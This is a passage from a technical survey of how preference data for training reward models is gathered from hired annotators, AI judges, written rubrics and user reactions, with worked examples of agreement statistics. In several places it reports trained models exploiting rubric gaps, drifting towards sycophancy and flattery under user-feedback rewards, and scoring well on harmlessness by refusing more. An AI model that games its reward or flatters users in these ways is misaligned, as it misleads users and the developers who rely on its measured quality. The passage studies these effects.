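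This project also used larger models and a different collection schedule, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement in its summaries came from closer contact between researchers and annotators. It explicitly used the researchers' judgment as the standard of quality, so high agreement with the researchers shows that annotators had learned that standard, but doesn't show whether other readers would share it.

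InstructGPT's prompts covered far more than summaries, including sensitive subjects, so OpenAI screened candidates for the labeling work. It compared their rankings and sensitive-content flags with the researchers' own, and graded answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. The approximate cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average grade of 6 out of 7. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

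OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without a screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened group. The main result therefore didn't depend on screening the evaluators. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* does not report training a model on unscreened annotators' labels, so it doesn't show whether screening improved the training data.

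Anthropic had annotators hold open-ended conversations with a model on subjects they chose. The model offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one the annotator picked. Anthropic largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But when it first reviewed its workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. It sampled workers' conversations to decide whom to keep, on the theory that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also judge replies well.

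Anthropic collected its harmlessness data by asking workers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful reply. Those conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations tended to get better. Anthropic believed this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. It recommended that other developers have annotators pick the reply that improves the conversation.

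Meta's project was far larger. Every week, Meta collected comparisons of answers from its latest models. It used separate guidelines and reward models for helpfulness and safety. For the safety data, annotators also marked which answers were safe. Meta discarded any pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers. This rule removes some mistakes, but it also removes cases where annotators disagreed with Meta's safety guidelines.

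### What annotators were judging

InstructGPT's annotators judged answers to other people's prompts and could skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Anthropic's and Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they had meant. But people judging replies to their own messages may favour replies that flatter or agree with them. Lambert credits OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with asking whether someone else should do the judging. Using a separate judge works for single prompts but is impractical in a live conversation, because the judge's choice determines what the writer replies to next.

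The wording of the question also matters. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate about how someone would use the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These are easier to answer, but they leave out harms that nobody thought to ask about.

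Even clear instructions may not change which replies people prefer. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them in detailed instructions that the model often invented websites. The workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work. Anthropic had not expected them to do much fact-checking, and the way it paid them may have discouraged it. It paid Mechanical Turk workers, who supplied about 80% of the data, per task, which gave them a reason to finish conversations quickly. It paid Upwork contractors by the hour and found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from them.

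### Ratings, rankings and ties

An early version of the 2019 project described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* asked annotators to rate answers from 1 to 10. The paper explains why the team stopped using ratings. Two good annotators often used the scale differently. When many ratings fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as annotators got used to the changing policy. Annotators who choose between answers don't need a shared scale, but their choices don't show whether the preferred answer was any good. Lambert notes that it may only be the less incorrect of the two.

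Ranking several answers at once saves reading time because the annotator reads each prompt only once for many comparisons. Before OpenAI removed ties, InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts yielded about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers annotators ranked for each prompt. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Meta asked annotators to compare only two answers at a time, mainly so that its budget would cover a wider range of prompts.

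Projects also differ on ties. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark similar answers as tied, then left the ties out of training. This spares annotators from inventing a preference but discards the information that two answers were equally good. If annotators have to choose, those who see no difference will pick at random, which makes the labels noisier. Over many similar pairs, however, their picks roughly cancel out, so the reward model learns to give such answers similar scores.

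Meta required annotators to choose the better of two responses and rate how much better it was on a four-point scale. Its helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better", and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", which is little better than guessing.

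Meta also used the strength of a preference to change the reward model's loss, by subtracting a margin from the score gap:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(gap − margin)) )

When the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, and the gap must grow to 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31. Using larger margins for stronger preferences therefore pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart. *Llama 2* reports that this made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on those pairs. The method relies on different annotators meaning roughly the same thing by "significantly better".

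Projects agreed less on what to do with weak preferences. Anthropic dropped the weakest ones and treated the rest equally. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs whose chosen answer was rated "significantly better" or "better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). But Stiennon and colleagues tested filtering and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than to drop. Removing workers who agreed less with others did not help either. Scale may explain the difference, since a team with a million comparisons can discard more than a team with 65,000 and still have enough data. Settling this would require an experiment that varied both the filter and the amount of data.

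### One label or several

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison rather than several, so that the same number of labels would cover more comparisons. Where they had enough overlapping labels, they found that the most common choice among three annotators was closer to the researchers' judgment than a single annotator's choice. They also drew about 10–20% of the questions from a pool shared among annotators, so that they could compare annotators and discuss disagreements.

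When each pair has only one label, it is hard to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion. A few labels per pair can show that people disagree, but estimating what share of them prefer each option takes many more.

Open-ended chat makes overlap harder to arrange, since no two workers have the same conversation. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's choices. Workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because it was harder to say which reply was better. Filtering by agreement would have penalised people for producing some of the more demanding conversations. Anthropic also tried judging workers by how well they reviewed others, but the results did not match its own spot-checks. In the end, it used neither method to filter workers.

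Written explanations are another check. Stiennon's annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the Reddit post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might have missed. Explanations can also show when someone chose an answer for a bad reason, but writing them takes time that annotators could spend on more comparisons.

### Why developers keep collecting new answers

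In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment, training sometimes failed when all the comparisons were collected at the start. Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on new answers as the policy changes. Developers therefore collect comparisons on answers from the model they are currently training. Such data is called on-policy, although Lambert notes that people use the term loosely to include answers from the current family of models, not just the latest version.

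The 2019 project went furthest in collecting labels while the policy was training. In its fully online experiments, the system retrained the reward model 19 times and paused whenever labels fell behind schedule. For about 65% of source texts, the resulting summaries beat those of a model trained with the same number of labels but only on comparisons of the original model's answers. On the style tasks, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers cautioned that training runs varied considerably and that they could not afford to repeat them many times with human annotators, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

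The online method also had practical problems. A bug in any part of the system broke the whole run, and by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with a full round of training between batches. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach. Anthropic updated the models in its chat interface roughly once a week for about five weeks, and Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model as new batches arrived.

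Successive batches of preference data are hard to compare because the annotators change along with the policy. Anthropic thought its workers had probably improved during the project, and that experienced workers might also have shifted towards more unusual conversations. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh answers from the updated policy could therefore come from better annotators.

Buying data this way also requires careful timing. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. A small one might cost around $500,000. Teams often discard more of the early batches while they sort out the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, they may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model they no longer trust. Teams can't always wait, because vendors schedule their annotators weeks ahead, especially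 those who can judge mathematics or code.

### Public datasets since 2024

According to Lambert, the largest recent releases of human preference data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. For HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), annotators compared pairs of answers that already had ratings and wrote a justification for each choice. Because the same answers had both ratings and comparisons, NVIDIA could fairly compare reward models trained on each, which is one of the few direct tests of an annotation format. Its best reward model used both kinds of label. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons and adds science, programming and languages other than English, for which NVIDIA used specialist annotators. Specialists can catch errors that a generalist would miss, but they are scarcer.

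PRISM (2024), an academic project led by Hannah Rose Kirk, was designed to show how preferences vary between people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. Each participant first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, so researchers can link ratings to the people who gave them, which InstructGPT's anonymous survey did not allow.

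Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Meta found that language models' answers to the same prompt tend to express similar values, so some annotators may never see the kind of answer they would prefer. It therefore generated deliberately varied sets of answers. This suggests a drawback of relying on fresh answers from a single policy, since annotators can choose only among the kinds of answers that policy tends to produce.

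### What frontier developers disclose

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined public documents for six model families and found that later releases devoted less space to how developers collected preferences. OpenAI disclosed that it had gathered more comparisons for GPT-4 but gave no number, and Chalkidis found no details of annotator hiring or selection for GPT-4 or its successors up to GPT-5. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that workers on outside platforms choose between model outputs, but it does not give the amount of data. Google describes human comparisons in similarly general terms in its Gemini reports, also without giving the amount.

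The developers of most commercial models don't publish their annotation guidelines, annotators' pay, raw labels or rejection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether a high agreement rate reflects clear instructions, easy comparisons or the removal of people who disagreed. Lambert reports that vendors' default terms often prohibit releasing the data, which explains some of this secrecy. As of 2026, he also knows of no open model that comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it.

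Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported for 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. His evidence included real prompts and leaked internal documents. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

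Other outlets' summaries of the investigation give more detail about the task. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, contractors write down what the user was trying to do, then rate several versions of a reply from 1 to 7. They also see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT. Recording the user's aim and seeing this summary could reduce the guesswork that InstructGPT's annotators faced, but the contractors are still judging on someone else's behalf, and the extra context makes the privacy problem worse. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles finds contractors for Mercor, which organises the work, and the materials do not identify the model being trained.

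According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, one reviewer reported pay of more than $50 an hour and guidelines that kept changing and often contradicted themselves. One person's account cannot show how common such contradictions are, but if guidelines changed, the same rating would reflect different standards at different times. The article also reports that reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, so a reply with a subtle error could still get a high rating for its tone and usefulness unless a separate check caught the error.

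## Labels from AI judges, written rubrics and user behaviour

A developer who needs more labels than hired annotators can supply has three common substitutes. A language model can compare answers in the annotators' place. A judge can mark each answer against a written list of criteria. A deployed product can record what its users vote for, rate or react to. All three produce a number that training can use, but what the number means depends on the source.

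### How an AI judge produces a label

AI labelling for this purpose goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model wrote two answers to a provocative prompt, and a judge model chose the one that better fitted a principle drawn from a short written list. People still wrote the principles but no longer judged each answer for harmfulness. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic trained one reward model on both these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

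*UltraFeedback* (2023), by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, extended AI labelling to general answer quality. GPT-4 rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers could turn the ratings into preference pairs by matching a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same prompt.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how to turn an AI judge's preference into a numerical label. The prompt contains instructions, the source text and two answers, and asks which is better, "1" or "2". The researchers take the probability that the judge gives to each digit and rescale the two so that they add up to 1. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ask again with the order swapped and average the results. If the judge gives answer A 80% when it comes first and 50% when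 it comes second, the label is 65% for A. The reward model learns to predict that 65%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.62 between the two answers. The label measures one model's uncertainty, however, and may be far from the share of people who would choose A.

Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model. The judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives a reward of 7.5. This method requires a judge call for every answer, but it avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes. When the judge was a small model, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over summaries from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels.

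Current systems often give the judge human guidance on the specific case. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), several people compare two reference answers to each training prompt, mark leaked or missing information, and explain their choice. The judge receives these notes before scoring the policy's new answers to that prompt. It also scores each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues' judge did.

### Human and AI labels on the same task

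Lee and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of human and AI labels. They had a large Google model relabel existing human-labelled pairs and trained two otherwise identical small policies, one on each set of labels. People then judged the policies' outputs.

| Task | Judge's best agreement with human labels | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
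| Summaries | 78.0% | Beat the starting policy 71% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | Beat the starting policy 63% of the time | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 88% of answers harmless | 76% of answers harmless |

People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, so the two were about equal. The AI-labelled policy did clearly better on harmlessness, but evaluators rated only whether each answer was harmless, so a policy could do well by refusing more often.

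The judge agreed with human annotators on 78% of summary pairs, but Lee and colleagues counted only pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the figure may not be comparable with the 73–77% agreement between people that earlier researchers reported for the same dataset.

Lee and colleagues found that AI labels that matched human labels more closely did not always produce a clearly better policy. On summaries, their smallest judge matched the human labels only 62.7% of the time, yet the policy trained on its labels beat the starting policy 68% of the time. The policy trained on the large judge's labels did so 71% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that random labelling errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, whereas a consistent bias does not. Lee and colleagues also trained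 two policies that differed only in how well their AI labels matched human labels, and the better-matched labels produced the better policy. They caution that two policies are too few to establish a rule. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that AI labels for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues captured people's preferences on easy pairs but were often wrong when the difference between the answers was subtle. They therefore used people only where the AI labels were likely to be wrong. To find those pairs, they trained a reward model on the AI labels and looked for cases where its scores conflicted with the labels. They reversed the labels that conflicted most strongly and sent people the less clear cases. After several rounds, this method matched full human labelling with 6–7% of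 the human work.

Labels from a very weak AI judge can appear to train a better model than human labels do. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with only 125 million parameters to label HH-RLHF. A larger model trained on those labels scored 65.9, against 64.4 for one trained on human labels. Using only the 30% of pairs on which the weak judge was most confident raised the score to 67.7. But the scores came from a gold evaluator, a separate reward model standing in for true quality. It may favour the same kinds of answers as the weak judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also prefer them.

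### A small human set that guides a large AI-labelled one

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of open reward models trained on a mix of human and AI labels. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and possibly far fewer, since the team reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000.

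The annotators, fewer than 20 in total, picked the response they preferred in each pair. For each pair they saw a set of criteria that a language model had drafted. They could use search engines and chatbots to check facts or run code, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

The first stage of the pipeline ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each pair the model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence, they searched the unverified pool for up to eight similar pairs. A group of language models then labelled these pairs by vote, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

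The second stage used no people. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified labels and used it to check the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair could keep its original label if this model and either the first-stage reward model or the AI judges agreed with it.

Liu and colleagues separated the effect of curation from that of quantity using an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave a reward model no better than the one they had started with. Training on just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, produced an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. They also compared ways of curating the first-stage data:

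| Treatment of the data after eight rounds | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, no human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Reversing the discarded labels added 4 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, which suggests that the unguided AI judges were poor at identifying wrong labels.

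How much human labels helped depended heavily on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the drafted criteria, and to 3.2 when they had search and AI tools as well. Most of the benefit came from checking the answers, which annotators in many earlier projects had little time or reason to do.

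Unguided AI labels matched the human-verified ones on 75% of questions with a fairly objective answer and 63% of subjective questions. With human examples and guidance, the figures rose to 93% and 84%, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools. This comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the annotators who made the reference labels had used AI tools. Liu and colleagues never got satisfactory results from automatic curation alone, but they couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at scale, so current models might do better.

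Other developers can now train against this reward model without collecting any preferences. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes such a recipe from Amazon. In its final stage, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored answers to 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. The team ignored the prompts' human labels during training and commissioned no new ones. On Arena-Hard v2, where an AI judge compares answers, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

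The borrowed reward model did not work on every kind of prompt. With prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues also excluded prompts with complex constraints, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met them.

An earlier stage of the same recipe shows how noise from an AI judge can distort training. The judge marked answers to research questions from 0 to 1 against a known solution, but its marks for the same answer sometimes varied. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer out of 16 earns 0.1 in partial credit and the rest earn nothing, that answer gets an advantage of 3.75, the same as if it had earned full marks. When Chang and colleagues removed the division, the policy did better on held-out questions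 at every evaluation.

### When AI judges agree with each other

If several AI judges give the same labels, the choice of judge matters little. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered 100 questions using six sets of retrieved passages, which gave 2,400 answers. In half the sets, the researchers had removed the passage containing the answer, so the right response was to decline to answer.

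Four AI judges marked every response. They first decided whether the model had attempted an answer and, if it had, whether the passages supported the answer and whether it was correct and complete. The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Criterion | Raw agreement between judges | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted an answer or declined | 99.9% | 0.998 |
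| Supported by the passages | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correct | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Complete | 91.5% | 0.722 |

The kappa for support is low partly because 86% of attempts were marked fully supported, so judges would often agree by chance.

A fixed rule then turned the marks into preferences. If the passages contained the answer, the rule went through the criteria in the order of the table and preferred the response with the better mark on the first criterion where the two differed. Otherwise, it preferred the response that declined to answer. One judge's marks gave 1,220 preference pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' marks, 91.7% kept the same preference and 1.2% reversed.

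The easiest criterion accounts for much of that figure. In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, one model had attempted an answer and the other had declined, and 99.8% of those pairs kept their direction. The published numbers imply that only about 62% of the other 263 pairs did. Those pairs were decided on support, correctness or completeness, the criteria on which a legal reader would most want a reliable judge.

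Even perfect agreement among the four judges would not show that they agree with people. The judges receive the same instructions, and language models are trained on overlapping text and often on each other's output, so they can share a mistake. If all four always prefer the longer of two answers, and people prefer the shorter one in 30 pairs out of 100, the judges agree with each other 100% of the time and with people 70% of the time. Disagreement, unlike agreement, sets a minimum for the judges' average error rate. If two judges choose different winners in 16% of pairs, one of them must differ from the human choice in each of those pairs, so their average error rate is at least 8%.

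In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, four AI judges and a group of human annotators compared a trained policy with the model it started from. The AI majority preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%, while the human majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. When they picked a winner, both groups favoured the trained policy by about the same ratio, but people called about 41% of the comparisons ties, against 23% for the AI judges. The human test was small and used non-experts, but it suggests that AI judges may report preferences where people see no meaningful difference.

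### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric score is usually a weighted average of the judge's marks. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the marks for each criterion and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, the score is

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Marks may be 0 or 1, or graded. Suppose someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can use ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A clearly warns of bleeding but gives no further advice. Answer B recommends paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist but doesn't mention bleeding.

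| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.60** | **0.50** |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **0.50** | **0.75** |

A wins with these weights, but B would win with the same marks from the judge if every criterion counted equally. The weights determine how many minor merits can make up for one serious omission. The legal study avoided this trade-off by ranking its criteria by priority, so an answer that the passages did not support could never win by being more complete.

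Experts can write good rubrics, but writing a new one for each question takes time, so developers often have a language model do it. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used human preferences to train such a model. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports on more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. The model received a reward of +1 when the preferred report scored higher under its rubric and −1 when it didn't. An AI judge also rewarded the model for rubrics that looked coherent and thorough.

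Lv and colleagues then tested the rubrics on expert comparisons held out from training. The rubrics identified the preferred report more reliably than generic rubrics or ones from an untrained model. This tests each rubric as a whole, so its total scores could rank the reports correctly even if an individual criterion were wrong or irrelevant.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, test a rubric for gaps before training begins, because policies learn to exploit them. One language model writes a bad answer that the rubric would still give full marks. For example, a rubric that only requires the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that says Paris and then places it in Asia. If another model confirms that the flaw is serious, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

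On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in one attempt. The gain was much larger on one set of mathematics problems (from 70.6% to 83.3%) than on general chat (from 64.4% to 68.5%). Language models carry out every step of the attack and repair, so a flaw that none of them recognises stays in the rubric.

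### Votes, reactions and clicks

Users know what they wanted from an answer, which an annotator often has to guess. They also give feedback for free, but nobody trains them or checks the feedback.

A user's vote between two answers shown side by side is the closest equivalent to an annotator's label, since it gives a preference pair directly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering out careless votes. The method shows answers from two different models, uses each user's voting history to estimate how attentive they are, and trains only on votes from attentive users.

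Liu and colleagues trained reward models on individual public datasets, including one of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The model trained on these votes was the best of the group at predicting other Arena votes, with 69.4% accuracy. However, it averaged only 61.7 over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on HelpSteer3, which used hired annotators. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the votes may not explain the whole gap.

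Most user feedback concerns a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers collected a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the model enough examples, and trained it to predict the probability of a heart, which became the reward. The oversampling makes the predicted probability much higher than the true rate, but it can still be used to rank answers.

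Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. When the researchers trained a policy with a larger weight on this reward, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. If the starting rate was 0.1%, that is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

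A heart is a narrow measure of quality. Users often gave one when saying goodbye but rarely for a refusal, even an appropriate one. Han and colleagues therefore combined the reward for hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Scores on both still fell as they gave hearts more weight, and optimising heavily for hearts produced replies that ended "Bye! Sending Love!"

User feedback on a single answer can depend on the prompt as well as the answer's quality. When users compare two answers to the same prompt, the prompt's effect on how favourably they rate answers cancels out. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots designed to be engaging, reports that the ratio of positive to negative feedback varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict feedback by recognising the type of request, without assessing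 the answer.

The same project found that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the full answer that followed, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the developers linked this to sycophancy in GPT-4o. After an experiment with direct optimisation failed, they kept the user signals only as additional scores for choosing among candidate answers in rejection sampling.

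## Measuring agreement between annotators

Preference labels rarely have a right answer to check them against, but a developer can give the same pair of responses to several people and see whether they choose the same one. High agreement suggests that other annotators from the same pool would have produced similar labels. It doesn't show that the preferred responses are better, because people, like AI judges, can make the same mistake.

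### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average it over every pair of people. Suppose two annotators each compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Second annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator chooses A** | 45 | 15 |
| **First annotator chooses B** | 15 | 25 |

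They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 70%. Some of this could be luck. Each annotator chose A 60 times. If both had picked A at that rate without reading anything, they would both have chosen A 36% of the time and both chosen B 16% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

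A negative kappa means that they agreed less often than chance would predict.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each one chose each label. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more and calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels combined. Different people can label different items, provided every item has the same number of labels. The two measures can give different values for the same data. If the first annotator had chosen A in all 30 split cases, chance agreement under Cohen's method would fall to 47.5% and Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.43. Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.375, because A would still make up 60% of all the labels.

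Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. For the table above it is 0.378, slightly higher than kappa because of a correction for small samples. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) uses alpha for items with four scores each on a scale from −2 to +2. Cohen's kappa handles only two scores per item, and Fleiss' kappa normally ignores the order of the values on the scale.

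Cohen's kappa also has a weighted version for ordered labels. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two labels, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

### When kappa adds little and when it misleads

In most preference tasks, "A" just means the answer on the left or the one shown first. If software randomises the order, annotators who ignore position will choose A about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and the formula reduces to

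kappa ≈ 2 × agreement − 1

When annotators choose between two options in randomised order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 70% therefore gives a kappa of 0.40, which adds no information beyond raw agreement. Lv and colleagues randomised the order in their study of research reports and found raw agreement of 71.4%, which converts to 0.428, exactly the Fleiss' kappa they report. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, reports 59.4% agreement on 240 comparisons with randomised sides, which converts to 0.19, close to the reported kappa of 0.18.

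The rule holds only when annotators have two options. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators could also say that neither answer was better. They chose A 43% of the time, B 37% and neither 20%, so chance agreement was about 36%. Their raw agreement was 59%, which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.36. This is about twice the kappa for the video comparisons, although raw agreement was almost the same.

*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) notes that researchers agreed on 60% of summaries in OpenAI's 2019 project but on 73% in the 2020 one. The 2019 task was to pick the best of four. If the 60% refers to that choice, chance agreement was about 25% and kappa was 0.47. Kappa for 73% agreement on two options is 0.46, so the researchers may have agreed equally well in both projects after correcting for chance.

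Kappa becomes hard to interpret when nearly every item gets the same label. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built a benchmark that tests whether chatbots know when to apply a remembered user preference. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs of situations:

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the pair a properly controlled comparison? | 99.5% | 0 |
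| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | Undefined |

On the second question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. Chance agreement was therefore 100% × 99.5% = 99.5%, the same as observed agreement, so kappa was zero. On the last question, both annotators always said yes, so chance agreement was 100% and the formula for kappa divides by zero. On the first question, the preference was meant to apply in only one of the two situations in each pair. Chance agreement was therefore close to 50%, and almost the same raw agreement gave a kappa near 1.

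The sample contained no pair that both annotators rejected, so the kappa of zero doesn't show that they guessed, and the sample provides no evidence either way about whether they would spot a bad pair. The slightly negative kappa on the third question is more informative. One annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap, which can't be seen from the raw agreement of 97.75%. Readers need both statistics and the number of times each annotator used each label.

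### What projects have reported

Most recent figures come from datasets that researchers have released or analysed in detail. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two of these datasets: MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The two OpenAI figures in the table, from 2020 and 2022, are mainly of historical interest.

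| Source | Task | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (historical) | Two summaries of a Reddit post | Annotators with each other | 72% raw |
| | | Researchers with each other | 73% raw |
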